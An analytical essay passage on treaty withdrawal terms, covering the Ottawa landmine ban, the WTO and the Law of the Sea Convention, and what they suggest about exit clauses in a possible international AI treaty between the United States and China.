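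The bar therefore applies if a state is at war on the last day of the notice period. A state that gives notice in peacetime and is invaded five months later cannot leave while it is still fighting. The war need not have anything to do with mines, and the article does not specify who decides whether a state is at war. American forces often fight abroad, so the bar could keep the United States in for years at a time even if nobody attacked its territory.

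Austria wrote the first draft in late 1996, with a supreme-interests clause and 90 days' notice for withdrawal. According to Maslen and Herby (1998), *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, some governments at a meeting in Vienna in February 1997 opposed any right to leave, because a state might use it in the middle of a war, when the ban was most needed. Mexico proposed a rule from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which a state may give notice during a conflict but is not released until the conflict ends. Others preferred something like the Austrian clause. Delegates bargained over the question at length in Oslo that September before settling on the present text.

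The treaty also forbids reservations, and several states failed to win an exception for wartime. One government proposed a "temporary arrangement" under which a state could use mines in exceptional circumstances for its national security. The rest firmly rejected this because they thought any such exception would undermine the whole treaty.

### What the United States asked for at Oslo

The United States stayed out of the negotiations until 18 August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference opened. Leklem, in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, reports that the changes it wanted included permission to keep its mines in Korea and a definition of a mine that would spare some of its antitank weapons. These mixed systems combine antitank mines with anti-personnel mines that protect them from tampering. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine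 Treaty*, the Americans had three such systems and tried to save them by adding the words "or near" to the definition of a permitted protective device. One negotiator told Velin that this amounted to mislabelling the mines.

The United States then added to its demands. The Institute for Policy Studies counts five amendments, which Washington presented as a single package: an exception for Korea, a waiver for mixed systems, an optional nine-year delay, an opt-out clause and permission to sign with reservations.

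On the weekend of 13 and 14 September, the Americans stopped asking for a permanent exception for Korea and asked for a nine-year one instead. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 15 September, 1997* (1997) summarises a New York Times story in which the revised offer still included a provision for withdrawal. Joyce and Black (1997), in *US scuppers global landmine ban*, describe this as a right for countries that were victims of aggression to leave, and Velin describes it similarly. That is narrower than a supreme-interests clause, but it would still have let a state under attack withdraw in wartime.

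The other delegations refused, and on 17 September the United States pulled out of the talks. The head of the American delegation, Eric Newsom, explained the decision that day (reported in RFE/RL 1997), and President Bill Clinton gave his own explanation in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997). Two days later Senator Patrick Leahy, a critic of the administration who had been to Oslo, listed its demands in a speech in the Congressional Record (1997). None of the three men mentioned a right to leave the treaty.

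| Account | Korea or more time | Mixed systems | Right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leklem, on the August aims | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Nautilus Institute, on the revised offer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RFE/RL, on Newsom's explanation | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Clinton, on why he would not sign | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Congressional Record, Leahy's speech | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

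The United States did demand a right to leave in wartime, but that demand looks secondary. Clinton said that the United States had insisted on two provisions, a transition period and the antitank mines, and that it was ready to sign a treaty that met its security needs. According to Velin, Clinton and the Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, discussed by telephone whether Washington might drop every demand except a long deferral. If the Oslo conference had granted only the right to leave, the United States would almost certainly have stayed out. It might well have signed without that right if it had won the two provisions Clinton named. This is less certain, because a president explaining a refusal on television has reason to pick the demands that the public will understand.

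The American demands to keep mines and to be able to leave when attacked also overlapped. Clinton's main worry was a North Korean attack on Seoul, where 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced an army of a million. A right to leave when under attack would have helped in that case only if the United States still had mines to lay, and after four years as a member it would have destroyed its stocks. Leaving is much less useful to a state that has already given up the weapons it would want to use, which may be why the Americans cared more about keeping their mines than about the right to leave.

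The other governments were able to refuse. African states made up about a third of the participants, enough to deny the Americans a two-thirds majority, and many had mines in their own soil. Delegates told Velin that a weaker text would not bring in China or Russia anyway. Joyce and Black report that Jacob Selebi, the South African who chaired the conference, said that what mattered was "a good treaty, not numbers". That argument would not work for an AI treaty without the United States or China.

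### Why China stayed out

China did not attend the Oslo conference, even as an observer. Its government has said that it shares the treaty's humanitarian aims. But it has also said that a country with long land borders must keep the right to defend itself with mines until it has an alternative. China instead accepted a weaker agreement that restricts how armies use mines without banning them.

These are objections to the ban itself. A supreme-interests clause would not have resolved them, because China would still have had to destroy its stocks. China may also have disliked the bar on leaving in wartime, but a government that rejects a treaty's main obligation has little need to argue about its exit terms. The case is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would react to a strict exit clause in a treaty it otherwise wanted.

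### Five states that left in time

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had all joined the convention despite Article 20, which bars leaving in wartime. Velin records that Finland flatly refused at Oslo, but Finland joined in 2012. The bar evidently did not trouble these governments much when war seemed unlikely.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed how Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states viewed the ban. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that all five deposited their withdrawal notices between 27 June and 20 August 2025. None was at war when its six-month notice period ended. The Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. The encyclopedia entry *Ottawa Treaty* confirms the Finnish and Polish withdrawals. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament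 treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

The five countries faced only minor consequences for leaving. At the members' annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025, some delegations said they understood the five countries' security concerns, while others disputed that the military value of mines could justify the harm. The final report expressed "regret" and called the departures a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too mild.

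Article 20 gives a government that fears war a reason to leave the treaty before one begins. If Poland had waited for a Russian attack before giving notice, it would have had to fight the whole war under the ban. All five governments cited Russia's conduct, so we can't tell how much Article 20 hastened their withdrawal, but their timing is consistent with that incentive.

### Ukraine's attempt to suspend

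By the time Ukraine announced in late June 2025 that it was quitting the convention, it could no longer leave in time. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) quotes the ministry's reasons. The ministry said that Russia, which never joined, was using mines on a massive scale, and that this gave the aggressor an advantage. It argued that nobody could have foreseen this when Ukraine signed and ratified the treaty, which therefore restricted Ukraine's right of self-defence under the UN Charter.

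Under Article 20, a withdrawal by Ukraine would not have taken effect until the fighting stopped. Ukraine instead suspended the convention. The United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025) reproduces its communication, a single sentence that suspends the convention from 17 July 2025 "in accordance with" the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. In parliament, 299 of the 334 members present had voted in favour and nobody had objected, according to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention*. Bereziuk's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention* reports that the decision applies until Russia's aggression has completely stopped. Ukraine therefore claimed to be free of the convention for the same period in which Article 20 would have kept it bound.

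Its legal argument was a fundamental change of circumstances, under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. The objections are strong:

- Members promised "never under any circumstances" to use mines. Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine remains bound by its obligations under the Anti-personnel Mine Ban Convention* argues that the negotiators deliberately left no exception for war.
- Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) maintains that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict at all.
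- The change has to be unforeseen. The ICBL (2025), the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, points out that in 1997 negotiators considered and rejected a temporary exception for conflicts with a state outside the treaty. That is close to a description of Ukraine's war with Russia.
- Suspension could amount to a reservation, which the convention forbids.

The third of these seems the most damaging to Ukraine's case, because Article 20 shows that the drafters expected some members to be at war. The clause does not distinguish between large and small wars, which weakens any reply from Ukraine that nobody in 1997 imagined an invasion on this scale. Ukraine also could not rely on the rule that lets a state suspend a treaty after another member's serious breach, since Russia was not a member.

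Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the states that formally objected at the UN to Ukraine's suspension of the convention, according to *States Parties Affirm* by Norwegian People's Aid. The Geneva meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, then ruled against the suspension. Its final report affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine to engage further within the treaty.

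Members of the convention can ask a state for clarification, send a fact-finding mission and request that it correct a problem, but the treaty provides no penalties, so it could not force Ukraine to comply. Many of the governments that might have imposed their own penalties were helping Ukraine fight. In late 2024, months before the suspension, the United States had announced that it would give Ukraine mines that the treaty barred Ukraine from acquiring. In December 2025 the United States also loosened its own rules. Abramson describes a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that removed the geographic limits on where American forces may use mines.

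Ukraine still lost the legal argument in public, and friendly countries were among those that said so. This harm was minor compared with the danger it faced from Russia.

### A similar bar in an AI treaty

The equivalent in an AI treaty would be a rule that no member may leave during a security crisis. It would look like a powerful restraint, because members would be most tempted to race during a crisis. American officials would probably ask what would happen if China were secretly building a superintelligence, and Chinese officials would ask the same about the United States. Ukraine's experience gives both countries a concrete reason to refuse such a rule, because Ukraine kept its promises and was still legally bound when an invader outside the treaty used the banned mines against it. The American demand for a way out could be dismissed as a bargaining chip in 1997, but that would be harder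 to do now.

A government that signed anyway would have reason to leave at the first sign of trouble, as the five states near Russia did. Their exits did little immediate harm, because a country that lays mines does not force its neighbour to lay more. But an early exit from an AI treaty could start the race the treaty was meant to prevent, because the other side would have to assume that its rival was leaving to do what the treaty banned.

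The members' response to Ukraine was also slow, with the ruling in Geneva coming almost five months after Ukraine's notice. If the United States or China suspended an AI treaty and ignored the objections, a ruling after five months might come too late to matter, and the other members would still need a way to enforce it against a great power.

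## The World Trade Organization: how the United States and China accepted binding rulings

The United States helped found the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, and China joined in 2001. The WTO can authorise penalties against members that break its rules. It is the best example so far of the two countries accepting a demanding treaty with some means of enforcement. Both stayed out of the landmine ban, even though it had no penalties for members that broke it.

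The WTO is also easy to leave. Under Article XV of its founding agreement, a member's withdrawal takes effect six months after the director-general receives its written notice, according to the Congressional Research Service. The member does not have to give a reason, and the article sets no penalty for leaving.

WTO rules cover farm trade, services and patents as well as tariffs, and members may not make reservations to the founding agreement. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the WTO replaced, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. In the WTO, a panel hears the complaint, either side may appeal to a standing Appellate Body, and the result takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. The loser is supposed to change its policy, though it may temporarily offer compensation instead. If it does neither, the winner can raise trade barriers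 against it. The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, describes this retaliation as a last resort.

A "binding" ruling still leaves a member some choice, because a government that can bear the retaliation can keep the illegal policy. The members of a treaty against superintelligence could not tolerate a government doing that. Trade agreements also contain escape clauses, and Rosendorff and Milner argue that many agreements would have been politically impossible without them. The WTO case is consistent with the theory that easy exit permits deep commitments, but it is not proof, because members had other ways out besides withdrawal and neither country ever had to vote on a version that was costly to leave.

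### Dole's deal with Clinton

Congress had to approve the WTO agreement, and did so in late 1994 through an ordinary bill, which did not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the bill had once seemed sure to pass, but President Bill Clinton's political weakness and the strength of the opposition had put it in doubt. Critics such as Ross Perot, who had run for president in 1992, feared that foreign panels would override American law. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, was getting about 2,000 phone calls a day.

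On 23 November Clinton and Dole announced a deal, recorded in the White House's *Remarks by President Clinton, Sen. Dole, Sen. Moynihan, Sen. Packwood* (1994). Five retired appeals judges would review WTO rulings against the United States and decide whether a panel had acted arbitrarily, committed misconduct or exceeded its powers. If they found three bad rulings in five years, Dole said, "we withdraw from the WTO".

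Mickey Kantor, the US trade representative, then described a milder procedure. After each of the first two bad rulings, Congress would ask the administration to renegotiate the process that had led to the ruling. After the third, Congress could pass a resolution asking the president to withdraw from the WTO, and the president could veto the resolution.

A reporter asked whether the judges were just a fig leaf, since any member could already leave on six months' notice. Kantor insisted that the plan was real. Dole answered more convincingly that a president of either party would be unlikely to quit a big trade agreement, and that the plan gave Congress some authority over the decision.

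Diplomats in Geneva publicly played down the deal as a national matter. Privately, according to Raghavan (1994), several from developing countries worried about its effect on the system's credibility. Their concern was the credibility argument from a treaty partner's point of view.

### What became law

In January 1995, Dole introduced a bill to create the commission. The Senate Finance Committee's *World Trade Organization (WTO) Dispute Settlement Review Commission Act* (1996) records the hearing held that May. Business witnesses liked the idea. But the bill called for serving judges instead of the retired ones originally planned, and Stanley Harris, a judge speaking for the federal judiciary, objected that the courts could not spare five judges and that the work might be unconstitutional. Congress never passed the bill.

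A different exit procedure did become law as Section 125 of the Uruguay Round Agreements Act, which approved the WTO agreement in 1994. The section was already in the bill before Dole made his deal. The House Ways and Means Committee had wanted it so that the executive would not decide alone whether the United States stayed in the WTO.

| | Dole's commission | Section 125 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | Judges find fault with WTO rulings | A report to Congress every five years |
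| What Congress can do | Seek renegotiation; after a third bad ruling, ask the president to withdraw | Vote to withdraw its approval of the WTO agreement |
| Can the president veto it? | Yes | Yes |
| Became law? | No | Yes |

Under section 125, the trade representative reports on the costs and benefits of membership, and any member of Congress then has 90 days to propose a resolution. A committee can't hold the resolution for more than 45 days, and a minority of senators can't block it by refusing to end debate.

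The House has voted twice on leaving the WTO. In 2000, a resolution from Ron Paul, a Texas Republican, lost by 56 votes to 363. Another lost by 86 to 338 in 2005. Nobody introduced one in 2010 or 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The WTO Withdrawal Resolutions*. Members of both chambers introduced resolutions in 2020, but neither chamber voted on them, and the House suspended its special procedure for such resolutions for the rest of that Congress. The latest attempt came in April 2025.

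Even a successful resolution might not withdraw the United States from the WTO. The law does not require the president to send the WTO a withdrawal notice, and the House committee concluded in its 2000 report that a resolution would only call American participation into question.

### Did the promise win votes?

The House passed the 1994 bill by 288 votes to 146 and the Senate by 76 to 24. The Senate margin makes passage look a little safer than it was, because the bill first needed 60 senators to waive a budget rule. It got 68, so nine of them could have stopped it by voting against the waiver.

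Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, told the 1995 hearing that the result had been in doubt until Dole's agreement, which gave Congress an "escape hatch" and allowed a number of senators to vote yes. Alan Holmer, a former trade official, said Dole had broken the deadlock. But both men supported Dole's bill and were praising him in his presence or before his own committee. Grassley also said he had never thought American sovereignty was in danger.

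Dole's endorsement may have mattered more than the judges. He was about to become majority leader, and he promised to write to every Republican senator urging support. He had also obtained assurances on farming and patents. The commission gave senators something to tell angry voters. Bob Packwood, the committee's Republican chairman, said members of Congress had sometimes passed protectionist bills that they knew the president would veto, so that they could tell voters they had tried. He denied that Dole's commission was political cover of this kind.

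The deal probably won votes mostly by giving senators political cover. Republicans controlled both houses from January 1995, with Dole leading the Senate, and they still let the commission lapse. This suggests that few senators had needed the new exit procedure itself.

Article XV lets a member leave the WTO six months after giving notice, and US administration officials were already citing that right to answer the complaint about sovereignty. A penalty for leaving would have undermined that answer, and a plan that ended in withdrawal would then have frightened the exporters who supported the agreement. The Senate waived its budget rule with only eight votes to spare, so a punitive exit term could have defeated the agreement.

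### China's price of entry

China applied to resume its place in GATT in 1986 and joined the WTO in 2001. *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System* (Qin, 2003) shows that its terms were unusual. Other new members had signed a standard protocol of no more than two pages, plus some commitments listed in a separate report. The main text of China's protocol ran to 11 pages, with nine annexes and another 143 paragraphs incorporated from China's report.

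Many of the extra duties concerned China's domestic policies. Under the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), China had to let markets set most prices and, within three years, allow all its companies to import and export most goods. It could enforce only trade rules that it had published. It also had to provide independent tribunals to review officials' decisions, and stop making foreign investors hand over technology as a condition of approval. The general WTO rules did not require existing members to do all of this.

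Other terms gave China less protection than other members had. The most contentious concerned dumping cases, which normally depend on whether a product sells for less abroad than at home. Investigators in the importing country could reject Chinese prices as distorted by the state and use figures from another country. If a Chinese bicycle sold for $80 both in China and abroad, there would normally be no dumping. But if investigators decided, based on prices in a third country, that it should have sold for $120 in China, they could find a gap of $40 and charge a 50% duty.

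Part of this clause expired after fifteen years, in December 2016. Beijing maintained that other countries then had to accept its prices. *Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China's Protocol of Accession*, an article in the Global Trade and Customs Journal, argues that the text did not make this change automatic. For twelve years, members could also restrict a surge of imports from China alone, on easier terms than under the normal rules for emergency protection.

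China accepted all this mainly because membership was worth so much to its exporters. Before China joined, the United States renewed normal tariff rates for Chinese goods one year at a time, so exporters risked Congress taking those rates away every year. The United States made the rates permanent when China joined. Jiang Zemin, China's president, and Zhu Rongji, its premier, also wanted outside commitments to help them push through reforms of state companies and the legal system.

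These terms made joining the WTO burdensome but added no penalty for leaving. Like any other member, China can leave on six months' notice, which would release it from the extra duties. Its acceptance of the protocol is good evidence that Beijing will take on intrusive and even unequal obligations if the benefits are large enough, but it provides very little evidence about whether Beijing would accept a penalty for leaving.

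China's bargaining position was also weaker in 2001 than it would be in talks about AI. It was applying to join an existing organization, and the WTO's accession article sets no limit on the terms members can demand. An AI treaty would need China from the start. In Meyer's theory, a rising state that accepts a poor share of the benefits should want an easy exit in return. China didn't have to bargain for one, because Article XV already provided it years before China joined.

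### What a member would lose by leaving

The WTO imposes no penalty on a state that leaves, but leaving could still be very costly. If the United States left, the other 165 members could raise tariffs on American goods and treat American companies worse than their competitors. More than 60% of American trade in goods and services is with countries that have no free trade agreement with the United States, so that trade relies on WTO rules alone. American companies would also lose WTO protection for their patents and copyrights. The Congressional Research Service notes that farm groups stressed to Congress in April 2025 how much their exports depended on membership.

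A state that left the WTO and changed its mind might find it hard to return. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement within months of leaving it, but a country that wants to join the WTO has to negotiate terms with the existing members. They could demand new concessions, as they did when China joined.

Loss of benefits is easier to impose than a punitive exit term, because the other members can withhold benefits without seizing anything or sending inspectors. It is probably also easier for a government to accept, because the country would leave with everything it owned when it joined. The Scher draft on superintelligence has both kinds of term. A country that left would lose the right to buy chips from members, which resembles losing WTO benefits, but it would also have to surrender or disable chips it already owned, which has no equivalent in Article XV.

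Losing a treaty's benefits deters a state from leaving only if it still values them. A country that already had enough chips to build a superintelligence might not mind losing access to more. Governments can also find substitutes for the benefits. The United States has recently made trade deals with Indonesia, Malaysia, Argentina and others, and many of the promises in them go beyond WTO rules (Shaw 2026, *Advancing America's Interests at the World Trade Organization's 14th Ministerial Conference*). The more market access the United States can secure through such deals, the less it would lose by leaving the WTO.

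### Staying in and disabling the appeals

Donald Trump openly questioned American membership during his first term, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *A WTO without the United States* (2026). The United States never left, but it found a way to escape binding rulings.

Every WTO member has to agree before anyone can join the Appellate Body. The United States began blocking reappointments in 2016, under Barack Obama, and later blocked all new appointments as well. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, which trade lawyers call an "appeal into the void". Because the body has no judges to hear it, the ruling never takes effect.

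China has won at least two large cases against the United States that ended this way. In 2020 a panel ruled against Trump's 2018 tariffs on Chinese goods. Washington appealed and kept the tariffs, including under Joe Biden (Do Hyun-jung, *이러려고 7년을 막았나*, 2026). In the second case, over American tax credits for clean energy, the panel's report came out on 30 January 2026 and the United States appealed on 24 February (South Centre, *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*, 2026). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called the ruling "absurd" (The Daily Star, *US appeals WTO ruling in dispute by China over clean energy subsidies*).

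Other governments have used the same loophole. The head of the WTO's legal division counted 25 appeals into the void by September 2026, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). But many losing governments have chosen not to appeal, so the system still settles some disputes.

A group of 130 members keeps proposing to fill the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body. On 25 September 2026 the United States blocked the process for the hundredth time (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026). The US explanation resembles Dole's complaint of 1994. The Office of the US Trade Representative argued in *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) that panels and appeal judges must not create new rules, because Americans would then be subject to rules that Congress had not approved.

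Dole had proposed that the United States respond to bad rulings by threatening to leave. The blockade had far fewer drawbacks for the United States, which kept the benefits of membership and broke no rule by refusing its consent. It also required no vote in Congress, because Section 125 gives legislators a say over leaving the WTO but not over an executive that stays in and stops the appeals. In December 2025 a senator complained, in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), that the administration had told the WTO it no longer supported equal treatment of all members. The administration had not informed Congress, which had written that principle into American law.

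The United States still takes part in the organisation's routine procedures. At the April 2026 meeting it submitted reports on its progress in complying with several old rulings. One report, addendum number 269, concerned a 2001 ruling on Japanese steel, and in it the administration still promised to confer with Congress about changing the law. The United States could therefore delay compliance for years even when the Appellate Body was working.

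Shaw, an economic adviser in Trump's first administration, told Congress in March 2026 that the United States should "accept the status quo" at the WTO rather than quit or try to rebuild it. It should keep the basic trade rules that farmers and companies rely on and make new agreements elsewhere. She thought the WTO's inability to agree on new rules might even help the United States, because China could not use such rules to constrain it.

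WTO members may already break trade rules to protect their essential security. In March 2026 the United States proposed that panels should not review such claims and should only "note the invocation", according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). A government could then set aside almost any trade rule by citing security, without giving notice or leaving the WTO.

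China has publicly taken the opposite position. Its commerce ministry called the WTO-centred system the cornerstone of international trade in a statement reported by CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster. China also helped found a substitute appeals arrangement in 2020, which had 61 members by March 2026 and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. China's participation is some evidence that it will accept binding rulings on trade even when it could avoid them. But the arrangement covers only disputes between its members, which do not include the United States.

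On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a WTO panel on American tariffs of 25% and 12.5%. It cannot block a second request, which Brazil can make at a meeting on 17 December, according to Veja's *EUA barram avanço de ação brasileira contra tarifaço de Trump na OMC* (2026). If Brazil wins, the United States can still appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

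A penalty for leaving would not have prevented the blockade, because the United States stayed in the WTO. It might even have made the blockade more attractive as an alternative to withdrawal. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if appointing its inspectors or judges required every member's approval. A government that wanted to resume forbidden work could block replacements until the current inspectors' or judges' terms ran out, while keeping its chips and remaining a member in good standing.

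Drafters could guard against this by letting inspectors serve until their replacements arrive, or by filling vacancies with a majority vote. Either rule would remove the kind of control that helped persuade American senators to accept the UN Charter in 1945. But a veto over appointments would let either country stop enforcement without facing the treaty's exit terms.

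## The Law of the Sea Convention and China's treaty practice

In 2016, a tribunal acting under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea rejected China's broadest claims in the South China Sea. China declared the ruling void but stayed in the Convention, even though it could have left on a year's notice.

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention sets out who controls what at sea. A coastal state gets a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles and an exclusive economic zone of up to 200, where it alone may exploit the fish and oil. Members also agree in advance that, for many kinds of dispute, another member can take them to a court or tribunal without their further consent.

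### The 2006 declaration

China ratified the Convention in 1996. Article 309, in the United Nations' *Final Provisions*, forbids reservations unless another article expressly permits them. Article 298 permits a limited kind of reservation. A member may declare without giving reasons, when it joins or at any later time, that it will not accept compulsory settlement of disputes about sea boundaries, historic bays and titles, military activities, some law enforcement, or matters before the UN Security Council.

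On 25 August 2006 China used Article 298 to exclude all of these categories. The declaration exempted China from the part of the Convention it liked least and left the rest in place, so China lost much less than it would have by withdrawing. Britain, France and Russia have used Article 298 too.

For the ten years before that, other members could have sued China over its sea boundaries. Beijing accepted this in 1996 knowing that it could opt out at any time before another member filed a case, so its acceptance doesn't necessarily show that it didn't mind outside judges.

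### The Philippines' case

The Philippines filed a case on 22 January 2013. To avoid the declaration, its lawyers left out the questions of who owned any island and where a boundary should run. They asked, among other things, whether China could claim resources everywhere inside the "nine-dash line" that it draws around most of the South China Sea, and whether particular reefs and rocks could generate an exclusive economic zone.

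China refused to take part in the arbitration. Under the Convention, a case can proceed without one of the parties, so the president of the Law of the Sea tribunal in Hamburg appointed the arbitrators whom China would have helped to choose. China did publish a position paper with three arguments in December 2014, and the arbitrators treated it as an objection to their jurisdiction.

China's first objection was that the dispute was really about sovereignty over islands, which the Convention does not cover. In October 2015 the tribunal agreed that such a dispute existed, but found that it could decide the Philippines' claims without saying or implying who owned the islands.

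China also argued that the two countries had promised to settle their disputes by negotiation, notably in a 2002 declaration between China and the Southeast Asian states. The tribunal held that the declaration was a political document that did not legally bind the parties or rule out other procedures.

China's third argument, the most difficult, was that the status of reefs and rocks is one step in drawing a sea boundary, and that its 2006 declaration therefore kept the whole matter out of court. The tribunal replied that a boundary is needed only where two countries' zones overlap, and that whether a country has a zone at all is a separate question. In its final award of 12 July 2016, it found that nothing in the Spratly Islands could generate a 200-mile zone, so there was no overlap near the disputed reefs and no boundary to draw.

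Beijing understandably felt cheated, since a government that excludes boundary disputes probably expects to have excluded the questions on which a boundary depends. But the Convention makes a tribunal's ruling on its own jurisdiction final, so a member has no legal right to ignore an award because it thinks the tribunal lacked jurisdiction.

The declaration did protect China on one issue. The tribunal would not rule on a standoff at Second Thomas Shoal between Chinese ships and Philippine marines living on a grounded vessel, because the standoff counted as a military activity. China could perhaps have used the same exception for its island-building at Mischief Reef, but it had always insisted that this work was civilian, and the tribunal accepted that description.

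The award held that China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources beyond the zones the Convention allows, and had violated the Philippines' rights. China declared the same day that the award was "null and void" and had no binding force. The Convention obliges both sides to comply, but it doesn't authorise trade retaliation as the WTO does. The Philippines had no other means of making China obey, and China kept its artificial islands.

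### Why China stayed

Leaving the convention would not have cancelled the award or stopped the case. Article 317 lets a member leave without giving a reason, but its departure does not affect any "right, obligation or legal situation" that arose while it belonged. If China had given notice on the day the Philippines filed, it would have remained a member until January 2014, when the proceedings were already under way.

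Withdrawal would have protected China only against later cases, and neighbours such as Vietnam would still have had a year to file their own.

China would also have given up a lot by leaving the Convention. The Convention is the legal basis for China's exclusive economic zone, although customary law would probably preserve most of China's rights there. Chinese organisations hold five contracts to explore the deep seabed for minerals, more than any other country's, and only members of the Convention can sponsor such contracts. As a member, China also has a say in the mining rules.

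Japan's Kyodo news agency reported in June 2016, a few weeks before the award, that Chinese diplomats had told Southeast Asian governments that China might leave the Convention if it lost. If they did, the threat didn't affect the result, and China didn't carry it out. China still uses the Convention when doing so helps it. In November 2024, it cited the Convention when it announced a territorial sea around Scarborough Shoal, which the Philippines also claims, and it then filed the charts with the UN.

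China has never published its reasons for staying in the convention, so this explanation rests on its incentives, all of which favoured staying. Ignoring one ruling did some harm to China's reputation and its neighbours' goodwill. Leaving would probably have harmed both more and gained China little, so a penalty for leaving would have made no difference. The United States made much the same choice at the WTO, though China, unlike the United States, defied a final ruling.

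### Why the United States never joined

Ronald Reagan refused to sign the Convention in 1982 because of its rules on deep-sea mining, which would have limited production, made companies share technology, and let other countries bind the United States to amendments without its consent. Under Article 316, an amendment on seabed mining binds every member a year after three quarters of members ratify it.

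A further agreement in 1994 dealt with most of this. It guaranteed the United States a seat on the council that must first approve such amendments by consensus, which amounts to a veto. Bill Clinton sent the Convention to the Senate that year, and the Foreign Relations Committee later endorsed it twice, but the full Senate never voted. In 2012, 34 Republican senators said they would oppose it, which was enough to defeat it. They objected to foreign tribunals and to paying an international body a share of the revenue from offshore drilling.

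The withdrawal clause did not win these senators over, even though it was about as easy to use as such clauses get. The two governments' positions on which disputes to exclude are also very close. The committee's draft resolution for joining would have excluded the same categories of dispute that China excluded in 2006, and it went further by letting the United States decide for itself, without review, which of its activities were military.

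### Courts and locked doors

The South China Sea case suggests that China may, in general, object more to foreign judges and inspectors than to limits on its right to leave a treaty. Some older treaties allow a fairly direct test of this hypothesis, because they contain both a court clause and a restriction on exit, and China had to decide what to do about each.

The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, either in general or through a clause in a particular treaty. In 1972, a year after taking over China's seat at the UN, the People's Republic refused to recognize the previous government's general acceptance. It has usually refused the clauses in individual treaties as well.

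| Treaty and year China ratified | How a member may leave | What China refused to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination against women, 1980 | No withdrawal clause | Arbitration and the World Court |
| Genocide, 1983 | Only at five-year intervals | The World Court |
| Torture, 1988 | One year's notice | Arbitration, the World Court, and inquiries by the treaty's expert committee |

The women's convention and the genocide convention are the more useful evidence on exit terms. The women's convention has no withdrawal clause, so the default rules of treaty law presume that a member cannot leave. China joined on those terms and refused only to have judges settle disputes. The genocide convention lets members leave only once every five years, with at least six months' notice, and China accepted this as well. It also joined the Geneva Conventions, which bar a member from leaving during a war.

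This only partly supports the hypothesis. Two of the three treaties expressly allow members to reject the court clause, so China gave up nothing by refusing it, and China had no reason to expect it would ever want to leave a ban on genocide. Most importantly, these treaties impose no penalty on a state that leaves. They show that Beijing tolerates restricted exit, but not that it would tolerate punitive exit.

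China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. The covenant has no withdrawal clause, and North Korea found it could not leave, so China's refusal to ratify might be evidence that costly exit terms deter it. But the covenant also protects free speech and fair elections, which give China more obvious reasons for holding back. In 2001 China ratified the companion covenant on economic and social rights, which has no withdrawal clause either.

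China's dislike of outside judges has limits too. It accepted binding rulings on trade when it joined the WTO, and since the late 1990s it has signed many investment treaties that let foreign companies take it to binding arbitration. But it has consistently kept outside judges away from territory, its treatment of its own people, and security, which is where a treaty on superintelligence would fall.

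China shares these practices with other major powers. The United States made a similar reservation when it ratified the genocide convention in 1988, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that still accepts the World Court's general jurisdiction.

### Inspectors at chemical plants

The record on inspection fits the hypothesis less well. For more than twenty years China denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as unfair, much as it had denounced the 1963 test ban, but it joined in March 1992. Joining required little of China, because it kept its weapons as one of the five recognised nuclear powers and international inspectors could visit only the civilian sites it offered. Any member may leave on three months' notice under a supreme-interests clause.

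The Chemical Weapons Convention was far more intrusive. It bans a whole class of weapons, and its inspectors routinely visit chemical plants, including commercial ones. A member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote to stop it. The treaty allows no reservations to its articles. China and the United States both completed their ratifications on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect.

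A year earlier, in the test ban talks, China had fought to make inspections hard to approve. How much it had to hide probably explains much of the difference. China declared no stockpile of chemical weapons, but it relied partly on secrecy to protect its small nuclear force. Joining the chemical treaty also had clear advantages, because members must not trade certain chemicals with non-members and the treaty obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons it abandoned in China during the Second World War.

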